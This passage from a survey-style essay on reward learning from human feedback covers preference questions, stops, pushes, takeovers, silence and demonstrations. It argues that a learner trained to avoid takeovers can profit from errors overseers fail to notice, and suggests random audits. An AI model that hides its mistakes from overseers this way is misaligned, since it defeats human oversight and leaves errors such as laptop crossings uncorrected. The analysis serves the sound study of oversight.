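$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(A)\big)}{\exp\big(\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(A)\big) + \exp\big(\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(B)\big)}$$

Here $w_l$ is the weight of the feature and $\phi_l$ is its amount in the clip. If $\beta_l = 0$, the feature has no effect on the answer.

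Suppose the robot arm in clip $A$ keeps well away from the person, which earns 2 points, but crosses the laptop, which loses 5. In clip $B$ it passes closer to the person, which earns 1 point, and avoids the laptop. Someone who considers everything compares −3 with 1 and picks $B$ 98% of the time. Someone with the same values who considers only the distance from the person compares 2 with 1 and picks $A$ 73% of the time. A learner can learn from both choices if it is told which question each one answered. But if someone is told to consider only the distance and still picks $B$ because $A$ crosses the laptop, the learner will treat the choice as one about distance and wrongly infer that they like the arm to pass close by.

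Twelve people tried the system, answering ten comparisons for each of two tasks under four conditions. The better starting estimate and the instruction each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both improved it more. The instruction also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload. However, the researchers had told participants what to value and told the robot which feature was uncertain. In a home, the robot might misjudge which feature the demonstrator had neglected.

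In simulations with one uncertain feature, the instruction helped at first, but the learned reward got worse as more answers came in, because they kept raising that feature's weight without providing information about how to trade it off against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance them all. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot learns, but haven't yet tested this with people.

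### Less noise or different values?

An interface that steers people's answers might remove errors or might change what the system learns to value. The grid game supports the first view. Everyone learned the same scoring rules, so changing the question couldn't change those rules. It changed how people turned them into choices, and in most cases the system then inferred the rules more accurately.

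The second view fits cases in which people have no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of research in which people formed their preferences while answering, from whatever the question brought to mind. If someone has never thought about whether a robot should pass behind them, a question about safety and a question about speed may produce two different preferences without distorting an earlier one. The grid game can't test this because its players were applying a scoring rule and had no stake in the result.

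People may also answer differently when they know what their answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have. It isn't obvious whether a developer should want people's own judgement or the norms they chose to teach.

A designer could check which of the two is happening by asking the same people about the same clips with two different wordings, then fitting each set of answers with the model that suits its question. If one reward function explains both sets, the wording changed only how people expressed what they wanted. If the two sets need different weights for the laptop, either the wording affected the values themselves or one of the models is wrong. In that case, the designer shouldn't choose a wording just because it gives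 the most consistent answers, since a question that leaves out the laptop can do that too.

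## Corrections: what stopping or adjusting an agent conveys

People who correct an agent choose when to step in, so the timing of a correction conveys information as well as its content. When people compare two clips instead, they answer a question that a designer or software chose.

### Stop, reject, take over, adjust

Overseers correct agents in four main ways. Someone overseeing a robot arm, for example, can stop it, reject a movement it proposes, take over with the joystick, or push it to adjust its path.

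| Signal | The moment | The action | The general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Something is wrong now, or soon will be | Carrying on is worse than standing still | Very little, because the cause could be anything in view |
| Reject | Little, because the agent is waiting for an answer | This proposal is unacceptable | Unclear, because the objection may be to the action, the method or the goal |
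| Take over | The agent is stuck or heading for trouble | What the person did instead | How to act in similar situations, mixed with the person's habits |
| Adjust | The plan is close to acceptable | Which way to change it | Which features deserve more weight, if the learner identifies them correctly |

Suppose a delivery is worth 5 points, standing still is worth 0, and the planned route crosses the laptop, which carries a penalty of $p$. Pressing stop counts as choosing to stand still, so it implies $0 \ge 5 - p$, meaning $p$ is at least 5. Pushing the arm onto a detour that loses 2 points implies only that $5 - 2 \ge 5 - p$, so $p$ is at least 2. The stop is stronger evidence that the plan was bad, but it doesn't indicate that the laptop was the reason. In an example environment, Larian and colleagues found that stops left more reward functions possible than any other kind of feedback,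 both with five signals and with unlimited data.

This calculation assumes that the person would rather have no delivery than this one. If they stop the arm to let a colleague reach past it and then restart it, the robot shouldn't infer anything about the route from the stop.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes two ways a learner can use an intervention. The learner can treat the intervention itself as evidence against the earlier behaviour, or it can learn from the corrected behaviour. Only the first is possible after a stop or a rejection, because neither provides a corrected behaviour.

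### Learning from a push

A push moves the arm at one moment, and the robot has to work out what it implies for the whole task. Losey and colleagues first spread the push smoothly along the planned path $\xi_r$, which gives a pushed path $\xi_h$. For each path, $\Phi(\xi)$ lists the total amount of each feature. The robot then looks for weights $\theta$ that make the pushed path score better than the planned one, without moving far from its current estimate $\hat\theta$:

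$$\max_\theta \;\; \theta \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert \theta - \hat\theta \rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

If the push increases a feature, the robot raises that feature's weight by an amount set by $\alpha$. It then replans the rest of the movement with the new weights.

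Suppose the arm carries the coffee high above the table and someone pushes it down. The push also slows the arm a little and swings it slightly away from the laptop. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the weights change as follows:

| Feature | Planned path | Pushed path | Change in weight, all features | Change in weight, largest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the table | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
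| Slowness | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Distance from the laptop | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.10 | 0 |

If the person only wanted the cup lower, the full update also teaches the robot to go slower and keep further from laptops. Losey and colleagues propose updating only the feature that changed most, which gets this case right. But if the person was worried about the laptop, the robot raises the wrong weight and learns nothing about the laptop. Which feature gets updated also depends on how the designer scales them, because doubling the scale of the laptop feature would tie it with the table feature.

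Twelve people tested both rules on a real arm. In one task, the robot carried a cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both weights were wrong, updating one feature at a time brought the final weights closer to the true ones. When only the height was wrong, the robot did better with that rule on the cup's angle, which it had known from the start, but worse on the height, which people were trying to correct.

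In both tasks, the one-feature rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what the robot had learned. But they pushed about as hard and as long with either rule, and the arm's movements during the task were about equally good overall. The researchers had shown everyone the desired path and explained how the robot would interpret a push, which people at home might not know.

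### Pushes that no known feature explains

Both rules assume that the push concerns a feature in the robot's model. If someone pushes the arm to keep it out of a video call and the robot has no feature for the camera's view, it will interpret the push as being about the table or the laptop.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use the person's effort to detect this. The robot calculates $u^*$, the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push $u_h$:

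$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\lVert u_h\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, $\lambda$ sets how much effort counts, and $\hat\beta$ measures the robot's confidence that it understands the push. If the smallest push has a squared effort of 4 and the person used 5, the excess is 1. If they used 12, the excess is 8 and the robot's confidence is an eighth as high. The extra effort probably served some purpose that the robot's features don't capture, so the robot learns less from the push.

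Twelve people tried this on a real arm. When they corrected something the robot had no feature for, the method learned better weights than one that treated every push as equally reliable. When the robot did have the feature, the two methods didn't differ significantly. But the method only keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing and doesn't help it learn what the person wanted. It also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people push.

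A robot can also fail to detect that it lacks a feature when one it already has seems to explain the person's behavior. In a related test, Bobu and colleagues asked people to demonstrate carrying a cup while keeping it away from their own bodies. The robot had features for the table and the laptop but not for people. From one starting position, some demonstrations also kept the cup away from the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the laptop was the reason.

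Once a robot has detected that its reward function is missing a feature, it can ask the person to demonstrate it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the person guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak, such as from above a laptop to well away from it. The robot trains a neural network to learn the feature from a few of these traces, assuming that the feature's value falls steadily along each one. It then adds the feature to its reward function and can use it to interpret later pushes (*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, 2022).

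Sometimes a robot has the right feature but is unsure how much weight to give it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot names the feature, such as the laptop, before it asks for a demonstration, so people don't have to work out the robot's mistake by watching it.

### What silence means

Most of the time, the overseer doesn't correct anything. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that this is evidence too, because choosing not to intervene suggests that the robot's behaviour was good enough. In their model, the probability that someone intervenes is

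$$P(\text{intervene}) = F(\Delta - c)$$

where $\Delta$ is how much better the person's own action would be than what they expect the robot to do, $c$ reflects the effort of intervening, and $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose going around the laptop is better by 3 points. If intervening is easy, with $c = 1$, the person steps in 98% of the time, so silence is strong evidence of approval. If they have to cross the room, with $c = 4$, they step in 16% of the time.

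The formula uses what the person expects the robot to do, because people usually have to decide before the robot acts whether to intervene. Someone who expects the arm to turn before it reaches the laptop won't intervene, even if the arm is about to go straight on.

In simulated tests on four tasks, Korkmaz and Bıyık's method did best or tied for best after 15 attempts at each. The simulated overseers intervened according to the model the learner assumed, which gave the method an advantage it may not have with real people.

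The model also leaves out people who aren't watching. Suppose an attentive overseer corrects 90% of bad movements and never corrects a good one. A good movement is then 10 times as likely as a bad one to go uncorrected. If the overseer looks away half the time, a bad movement goes uncorrected with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$, and the ratio falls to about 1.8. Silence is also weaker evidence that a movement was good if the person reacts late or their camera doesn't show the laptop.

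*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) tested what happens when a learner ignores this problem. People supervised a simulated car and took over when it drove badly, sometimes too late. The table shows how often the trained car crashed or ended its drive early by leaving the road or entering the wrong side of it.

| What the learner used | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
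|---|---|---|---|
| Only what people did after taking over | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Takeovers, with silence as approval | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| Takeovers, with a rating of how late each one was | 34% | 24% | 40% |

Treating silence as approval helped a little at the roundabout, but on the highway the car drove fastest and always crashed or left the road. In the method that did best, people rated each takeover on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash they could no longer prevent. The learner could then give more weight to silence from an alert driver than from a distracted one. It also learned from extra unsupervised drives, and without them its failure rate on the highway was 50%.

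Overseers can also interrupt good behaviour. In a simulated landing task in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), researchers deliberately intervened at some speeds that an expert would have used. The learner, which was trained to avoid interventions, learned to approach the landing area more slowly than the expert. Similarly, a nervous overseer who keeps stopping a robot arm may teach it to move too slowly, even if they only wanted it to avoid the laptop.

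### What a refusal refers to

Suppose a coding agent asks to delete a folder of old log files to free disk space, and the user clicks "deny". If the user needs those particular files, the agent could delete others. If they don't want it to delete anything, it should compress the files instead. If they don't want it to free disk space at all, it should drop the idea. When these three reasons are equally likely, the agent needs 1.58 bits of information beyond the click to identify the right one.

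When a user refuses to let an agent delete a folder, the agent may ask to delete another one if it always interprets refusals as narrowly as possible, or abandon work the user wanted if it always interprets them as broadly as possible. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let people distinguish between denying one action and ruling out an approach.

An interface could do this by replacing "deny" with "not this one", "not this way", "not this goal" and "not now". These four answers can carry up to 2 bits, but they give a tired user more to read. It may be better to keep "deny" and have the agent ask a follow-up question only when the possible reasons would lead it to do different things. For example, it might ask "May I compress the files instead?" A "yes" shows that the goal is acceptable, but a "no" could still be about either the method or the goal. After a stop, the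 robot arm could ask whether to wait, go around the laptop or put the cup down. A short spoken reason could answer several of these questions at once.

### Takeovers as training data

When a person takes over from an agent, they signal that something is wrong and also show the agent what to do. The usual way to learn from a takeover is to record what the person does after taking control, add it to the training data, and train the policy to imitate it. The same approach could work when a programmer stops a coding agent and finishes a function by hand.

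The recordings also contain artefacts of the handover. People hesitate or move abruptly as they take control, so the training method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers a fleet of 96 robots, uses only stretches in which a person supplied every action. For humanoid robots, *ROVE* (2026) cites evidence that a mismatch at the moment of takeover can make the robot's hand jump, and it treats all takeovers as data of mixed quality.

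Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, studied when people intervene. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, which produced about 40,000 steps under human control. The quality of the robot's latest action hardly predicted when people took over. They tended to step in after the robot had made no progress for a while. This conflicts with Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, in which the decision to intervene depends only on the current situation. It also means that a learner may be wrong to attribute a takeover to the action just before it.

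The finding also suggests that people may overlook mistakes that don't slow the robot down, such as carrying coffee over the laptop. But the study measured only progress towards completing the task, so it didn't test whether people would intervene to stop such a mistake.

People's corrections were also worse than their full demonstrations, and the trained robot often preferred a different action. Teegavarapu and colleagues think this is partly because there are several good ways to do a task, such as gripping an object from the left or the right. Their method therefore gives the robot a bonus for the actions people took, rather than relying on imitation alone. An ordinary learner would also credit some of this bonus to the actions that led the person to take over, so the robot could learn to get into trouble. To prevent this, the method estimates the value of later situations without the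 bonus. It achieved 10–50% higher success than competing methods in simulation and on real robots.

### When the person takes over

The timing of a takeover determines what the recording contains. If someone takes over when the cup is already above the laptop, the robot learns how to get away from there but not how to avoid going there. Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on three datasets of equal size that differed in how late a program acting as the expert took over. The humanoid scored 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones.

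Taking over too early also wastes effort. In *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated expert took over at six different points in a task that required opening a drawer and grasping an object at an unfamiliar angle. After training on the same number of expert actions, the robot succeeded 42% of the time if the expert had taken over immediately and 78% if the expert had waited until step 80. When the expert took over early, many of the recorded actions covered parts of the task that the robot could already do. This result is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' because they measured delay from the robot's mistake, not from the start of the task.

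Zhao and colleagues also developed a robot that decides when to ask for help and adjusts its timing by watching what the expert does next. It asks earlier next time if the expert begins by reversing its last movement, and later if the expert does what it would have done anyway.

### Errors that nobody corrects

The main argument for corrections is that they come where the agent goes wrong, while much of a demonstration shows things the agent can already do. In theory, corrections also slow the growth of errors. A robot that has only copied demonstrations may make a small mistake, end up in a situation that no demonstration covered, and make a larger one. Its error can therefore grow with the square of the task's length. With feedback on its own behaviour, the error grows only in proportion to the length.

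But Zhao and colleagues found that this efficiency depends on when the expert takes over. They compared training data across 15 combinations of task and robot model, with the same number of expert actions each time. When a simulated expert took over only after signs of failure, the robot did worse than with complete demonstrations in 12 of the 15. When the robot requested takeovers using their method, it did better than with demonstrations in all 15, but with an earlier request method it did worse in 8. On a real robot that plugged in a cable, even the late takeovers beat demonstrations, though the paper reports only selected runs of 30 trials.

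All these comparisons measured whether the robot completed a task, so they don't show how well corrections teach limits that are easy to miss. Suppose that in 1,000 deliveries, the arm fumbles the cup 50 times and crosses the corner of the laptop another 50 times. The overseer takes over whenever they notice an error, but they notice 45 of the fumbles and only 5 of the crossings, because the camera hides depth. If training eliminates the fumbles and changes nothing else, takeovers fall from 50 to 5, while errors fall only from 100 to 50.

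A developer who judges the robot by how rarely people take over will overestimate this improvement. If the training also penalises takeovers, the robot gains as much by making a mistake that nobody sees as by avoiding it. The problem may get worse as the robot improves, since Zhu and colleagues expect people to trust it more and step in later.

Corrections therefore efficiently fix failures that people can see in time, but developers need another way to find the rest. They could check a random sample of the deliveries that nobody corrected. In this example, checking 100 of them with a depth sensor after training would reveal four or five crossings on average.

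## Demonstrations: what performing the task through an interface conveys

Unlike a correction, which covers the moment when something goes wrong, a demonstration covers the whole task. Someone who uses a joystick to steer the coffee to the notebook shows the robot a route, a speed and an end point without having to describe them. The recording also includes any movements the person made only because of the joystick.

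### Copying and inferring

A robot can learn from a demonstration by copying the actions or by inferring the reward function behind them. Copying is called imitation learning. In its simplest form, the policy outputs one action for each observation, and training makes that action as close as possible to the demonstrator's:

$$\min_\pi \sum_t \lVert \pi(o_t) - a_t \rVert^2$$

A policy trained to minimize squared error learns the average of the demonstrated actions. If some demonstrations go left around the laptop and others go right, the policy can carry the cup over the laptop, as policy blending can. Many newer policies avoid this by learning the range of actions people took and picking one of them.

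Inferring a reward function from a demonstration is called inverse reinforcement learning. The robot uses the choice formula described earlier to look for a reward function that would have made the recorded trajectory a good choice, then finds its own way to earn that reward. This can work when someone rearranges the table, but it depends on what the robot assumes the person could have done instead. Copying doesn't need that assumption, but the robot can't separate what the person wanted from how they happened to do it.

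### Many bits, few of them about the intention

A one-minute recording of seven joint angles, stored 30 times a second at 10 bits each, contains 126,000 bits. The person's deliberate choices supply about 10 bits per second, or roughly 600 of the total, and some of these choices are about operating the joystick, such as when to switch modes.

Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, write the mixture as

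$$(s, a) \sim \phi_x(\pi_H(s), \rho)$$

Here $\pi_H(s)$ is what the person would do in state $s$ if they could act directly, $\rho$ describes how the robot and its surroundings respond, and $\phi_x$ is the change device $x$ makes. For example, a joystick makes straight lines easy, so joystick recordings contain more of them. The learner receives only the states and actions on the left, which many combinations of person and device could have produced.

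### When the operator knows more than the robot sees

An operator may also act on something that the robot's cameras didn't record. The Maniformer team tested this in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* with a two-armed robot that had to pick up a block using the nearer hand. The block started outside the robot's view. The team fine-tuned the same robot model on three kinds of demonstration and ran 30 trials with each:

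| What the operator did | Robot chose the correct arm | Robot picked and placed the block |
|---|---|---|
| Stood in the room, saw the block and reached for it | 50% | 33% |
| Used the robot's view, but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Made the robot lean over and look, then reached | 100% | 60% |

Guessing which arm to use would be right 50% of the time. When the operator reached without looking, the same image came before left-handed and right-handed reaches, so the robot could not have learned which arm to use from any amount of such data. Giving the operator the robot's view didn't help by itself, because the operator still relied on knowledge the recording lacked. The 47-point gain in choosing the arm has a 95% confidence interval of 27 to 64 points. With so few trials, the gain in completed tasks, from 40% to 60%, could be due to chance.

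Demonstrations that are consistent to the operator can look inconsistent to the learner. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) relates this effect to the "imitation gap". Suppose the person carrying coffee slows down when the cup is full, but the robot's camera can't see into the cup. The robot gets examples of fast and slow trips with no visible reason for the difference. It may settle on a medium speed or vary its speed at random, but either way it doesn't learn to slow down when the cup is full. Making the operator work from the robot's cameras would expose the problem, because the operator would have to tilt a camera towards the cup before deciding how fast to go.

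### How much of a detour a robot keeps

The Maniformer team also measured how much of an operator's wasted motion a policy retains. In the task, the robot's right arm moved a block, and then its left arm did the same. The team trained four models on 100 demonstrations each, with pauses and detours in 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% of them. The demonstrations with pauses and detours had wrist paths 33% longer on average than the clean ones and about 1.8 times the jerk (the rate of change of acceleration, a measure of how rough a movement is).

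| Share of demonstrations with detours | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path in the demonstrations | 0.83 m | 0.88 m | 0.97 m | 1.04 m |
| Wrist path of the trained robot | 0.94 m | 0.97 m | 1.06 m | 1.13 m |
| Jerk in the demonstrations (rad/s³) | 3.29 | 3.82 | 4.73 | 5.46 |
| Jerk of the trained robot (rad/s³) | 3.23 | 3.28 | 3.98 | 4.21 |
| Time the trained robot took | 25.3 s | 28.6 s | 29.5 s | 32.6 s |

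Between the first column and the last, the robot kept about 90% of the extra path length but only 45% of the extra jerk, and it took 29% longer. Jolts probably occur at different moments in different recordings, so they partly cancel out when training fits one policy to all of them. Detours last longer and are harder to average out.

Smoothness is a poor test of whether the data are clean. With 20% detours, the robot's jerk had hardly changed, but the robot was already 3.3 seconds slower. The robot plans its motion in short chunks, and the mismatch in speed where one chunk meets the next had also risen, from 0.36 to 0.58 of the earlier speed.

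These figures come from one task, one model and one way of representing actions. The team warns that some of its data-quality results rest on a single training run, and it doesn't report how many runs each average covers or how often these four policies succeeded. The direction of the effect is believable because training rewards a policy for matching the demonstrated path, whatever caused that path. But the 90% figure may not hold for other robots.

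### When a detour looks like a preference

The detour test measured inefficient motion but not mistaken values, since policies that copy actions have no explicit reward function that could be wrong. Whether one can infer mistaken values from inefficient motion depends on how the learner uses the recording.

Suppose the notebook is 40 cm to the right of the cup and 30 cm further away, and the joystick moves the arm along only one axis at a time. The person moves the cup right and then forward, a distance of 70 cm, although the diagonal is only 50 cm. A learner that copies the demonstration will repeat this path, while one that infers the reason for it, and assumes the diagonal was available, will conclude that the person accepted 20 cm of extra travel to avoid the middle of the table. The person may have wanted to avoid the middle if the laptop is there, but they would have taken the same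 path on an empty table.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, show how this can turn a person's wishes upside down. They imagine someone who wants to keep the coffee upright but controls the arm so poorly that the best they can do is spill 75% of it. To put numbers on this, suppose one candidate reward function gives 1 point for each quarter of the cup kept, another gives 1 point for each quarter spilled, and the person's reliability is $\beta = 1$. The demonstration favours a different candidate depending on what the robot thinks the person could have done:

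| Spills the robot thinks were possible | Probability of this demonstration if the person wants to keep the coffee | Probability if the person wants to spill it | What the robot infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 3% | 23% | Spilling, by 7.4 to 1 |
| 75% or 100% | 73% | 27% | Keeping, by 2.7 to 1 |

More demonstrations of the same kind make the mistake worse. After three, the robot with the wrong list favours spilling by about 400 to 1.

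Watching more demonstrations is also a slow way to learn what a person can't do, because people try to show their best attempts. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if someone can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and chooses with $\beta = 5$, the chance of seeing even one flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

They solve this by assuming that the person had few alternatives. The robot compares each demonstration with noisier versions and with versions that need fewer or steadier joystick inputs. They prove that, if the person always picks their best option, a robot that assumes too few alternatives will at worst learn nothing, while one that assumes too many can become certain of the wrong reward.

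Ten students tested the method by using a two-dimensional joystick to control a seven-jointed arm. In one task, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. The standard method learned to reproduce the tilt, while the new method came closer to the true reward weights. This is more direct evidence that an interface can distort inferred values than the detour test was, though the study is small and the researchers imposed the limitations themselves. The new method could also make the opposite mistake and treat a slight tilt that someone chose as the best they could manage.

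Another approach is to ignore the route and keep only the goal. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, recorded people picking up an object with a joystick that moved a robot arm along one axis at a time. A policy that copied them took 100 seconds. Their own method took 12, because it learned only how close each state is to the goal and let the robot find a faster way there. If $f(s)$ is that closeness, the reward for a step is

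$$f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t)$$

Over a whole trip, these rewards add up to the closeness at the end minus the closeness at the start, so every route to the notebook earns the same total, and discounting favours the fastest. In one simulated test, the demonstrator went along two edges of a square grid and the robot learned to cut across the middle. This shortcut is ideal if the demonstrator took the longer route because of the joystick, but if they were avoiding a laptop, the robot would carry the coffee over it.

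Neither copying nor this kind of inference can distinguish the two corners using the recording alone, but an engineer could do so with two more demonstrations. If the corner disappears when someone removes the laptop, the person was avoiding the laptop. If the laptop stays but the corner disappears when the person guides the arm by hand, the joystick was probably responsible.

### Why filtering by success doesn't work

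A filter that discards only failed demonstrations would keep some bad ones. The operator who went straight to the hidden block picked the correct arm, and an operator who takes a detour usually still delivers the object.

Successful demonstrations can also teach methods that don't work for the robot. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) describes a person picking up a spoon by the edge of its head. A robot using the same grip may drop the spoon. Sorting demonstrations by hand is slow, and even experts find it hard to spot the unreliable ones. In *CUPID* (2025), every demonstration in the training set succeeded, but removing some of them could still improve the policy. Selecting demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality sometimes produced worse data than selecting them at random. *CUPID* instead estimates how each demonstration affects the trained robot's performance,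 which is a better test as long as the performance score includes everything people care about.

In the coffee task, filtering demonstrations by success could do harm. If success means that the cup ends up beside the notebook, the filter would keep a demonstration in which the person carried the cup over the laptop. It would also discard the only recording of the rule about hands, because in that one the person abandoned the delivery when a colleague reached across the table.

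Maniformer recommends judging demonstrations by path length, smoothness and duration as well as success. This would catch many detours, but it could also flag deliberate ones. If the direct route is 60 cm and the route around the laptop is 80 cm, the careful route is 33% longer, the same excess as in the paper's bad demonstrations. Maniformer also recommends keeping motions that serve a purpose, such as avoiding an obstacle, together with the information that explains them. Software can't identify those motions from path length alone, so either the operator has to mark which detours were deliberate or the designer has to fix the interface that causes the others.

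*Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025) describes one such fix. When a motion is awkward to steer, the operator starts a preprogrammed movement by voice or with a button, and the recording includes the command. The policy then learns when to give the command, instead of learning to copy a clumsy attempt at the motion. The resulting policies were better, but the programmer now decides how that movement is performed.

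### What different ways of recording keep

The choice of device affects which parts of a person's skill reach the recording.

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick or similar controller | Motions the robot can perform, with the commands that caused them | Adds straight lines, pauses and corrections; usually loses touch |
| Guiding the arm by hand | Direct control of the path, and a feel for the arm's limits | Loses the force of contact unless the arm has a force sensor |
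| Remote control with force feedback | The person's response to contact | Needs more complex equipment |
| Hand-held copy of the gripper | Natural movement and contact | Loses the limits of the robot's arm |
| Filming a person's hands | Natural movement in many places | Loses grip force and any record of robot actions |

Li, Cui and Sadigh compared guiding a robot arm by hand with using a virtual-reality controller or a SpaceMouse, a small joystick that moves in six directions. One person gave 100 demonstrations with each method for each of three tasks, and the researchers tested each trained policy 20 times. Hand-guiding produced the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass, but not for pressing a bottle of hand sanitiser. While someone presses the pump, the arm's recorded position is where the pump stopped it, so a robot that returns to that position touches the pump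 without pressing it.

In the same study, 12 students found hand-guiding less mentally demanding but more tiring than remote control, and most would have chosen remote control for collecting a large dataset. Combining a few hand-guided demonstrations with many from the virtual-reality controller worked best in the two tasks where the researchers tried it. For the glass, a mixture totaling 100 demonstrations gave 75% success and 100 hand-guided ones gave 70%, a difference of one trial in 20.

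Force feedback can restore part of what remote control loses. *PACE* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrations by one operator, who inserted a two-pin plug using the same device with force feedback on or off. The average peak force was 10.0 newtons with feedback and 16.7 without. Policies trained on the demonstrations with feedback succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 21 of 30 for those trained on demonstrations without it. For a simpler kind of policy, the counts were 17 and 7. The comparison used only one operator, and it was limited to one task because operators without feedback succeeded less than 30% of the time on the other tasks, too rarely to collect enough demonstrations.

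People who can't feel an object may squeeze it harder than they mean to. In a *Prometheus* (2025) test, people moving an egg by remote control used 36% less force when they could feel it. The robot's controller also affects force. In representative runs from the Maniformer team's door-opening test, the peak force was 120.5 newtons when the arm followed its commanded path stiffly and 34.6 newtons when it yielded to the door. A learner that treats recorded force as part of the operator's way of handling the door would learn very different behavior from these recordings, though the operator wanted the same thing each time.

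A person using a hand-held gripper feels the object directly, but no robot is present to show which movements its arm can make. In *RUMI*, Avdiu, Bien and colleagues (2026) asked five people to move a box with such a device. In 16 of 50 demonstrations, the movement would have exceeded the robot's joint limits. That fell to 3 of 50 when a headset showed a virtual robot following the device. The headset also helped people start from a consistent position, so the virtual robot may not account for all of the improvement.

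Filming people lets them demonstrate a task without holding a device. In *HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), a person performed four tasks while wearing camera glasses, and software replaced the person's arm in the video with a drawn robot gripper. A robot trained on 30 minutes of video per task succeeded in 92.5% of trials, compared with 51.2% for a different learning method trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation. When the same learning method was used for both on one task, serving bread, the success rates were 95% and 65%. Part of this advantage comes from speed. A filmed demonstration took about 40 seconds and a teleoperated one about 60, so half an hour allows about 45 filmed demonstrations or 30 teleoperated ones.

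*HumanEgo* reduces the hand to a gripper that is either open or closed, so it can learn where someone holds a paper cup but not how gently. *HumanScale* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in larger datasets. Videos of people cover more varied tasks and places, while teleoperation matches the robot's body, so it trains on video first and then on a smaller amount of robot data.

### What a perfect demonstration leaves out

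Even an expert with an ideal device and the same view as the robot can demonstrate only how to handle the situations that arise. If someone reaches across the table in one delivery out of 200, there is a 61% chance that no one will do so in 100 demonstrations. The robot then can't learn the rule about hands from them, whether it copies the expert's actions or infers the goals behind them.

Demonstrations also leave out anything the person can't do through the device. The earlier humanoid systems measured in *ExtremControl* all had latencies above 150 milliseconds, which is too slow for reliable ping-pong. Turning an object within a robot's fingers is hard to demonstrate by ordinary teleoperation, so *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026) adds an assistant called IMCopilot for this. If a movement is missing from the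 dataset, the learner can't infer whether people disliked it or couldn't perform it.

Demonstrations also don't show the reasons for a limit unless some of them test those reasons. Staged demonstrations could help, such as one with a lid on the cup and one with the laptop closed. If ten yes/no circumstances have independent effects, one or two demonstrations for each might be enough, but if their effects depend on one another, there are 1,024 combinations to cover.

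Even then, a person carrying a closed cup may still go around the laptop, because the detour takes only a moment and they are used to it. The robot would see the same route with and without the lid, and could reasonably conclude that the lid makes no difference.

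## Prior knowledge and language: when a few signals are enough

The robot that saw the same detour with and without a lid could have learned the difference from one sentence: "I only avoid the laptop because of spills." If the robot already understands what a spill is and what a lid does, the person only has to tell it the reason for the detour.

### The selection argument

This is the best argument that narrow channels lose little. A robot that can already do 4,096 tasks needs at most 12 bits to know which one to do, and a single word can supply them. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* raises a similar possibility for values. If a value is common in a language model's training text, later training may only have to create a pointer to it. The argument needs three premises:

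1. The learner can already represent what the person wants.
2. The signal selects that intention and not a close rival.
3. The selection still holds in new situations.

Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the amount of feedback a robot needs. Identifying a possibility that has probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so identifying one of 1,024 equally likely intentions for the coffee takes 10 bits. If the robot's prior knowledge leaves only four of them likely, 2 bits are enough. For a judge who is right 75% of the time, the minimum number of answers falls from about 53 to 11.

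The saving depends on the prior being right, as the table shows:

| What the robot assumes at the start | Bits needed if the intention is one of the four | Bits needed if it is one of the other 1,020 |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 are equally likely | 10 | 10 |
| The four share 99% of the probability | 2.0 | 16.6 |
| Only the four are possible | 2 | No number is enough |

Suppose one of the ten conditions is that the arm must stay out of a camera's view, and the robot has ruled that out. It has two questions left. It asks whether it may pass above the laptop if the cup has a lid, and whether it may move fast if the cup is half full. A person on a video call answers "no" to both. The robot concludes that it must never pass above the laptop and must always move slowly. It then carries the cup past the side of the laptop, in front of the camera. It won't ask anything else, because it calculates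 that no uncertainty remains.

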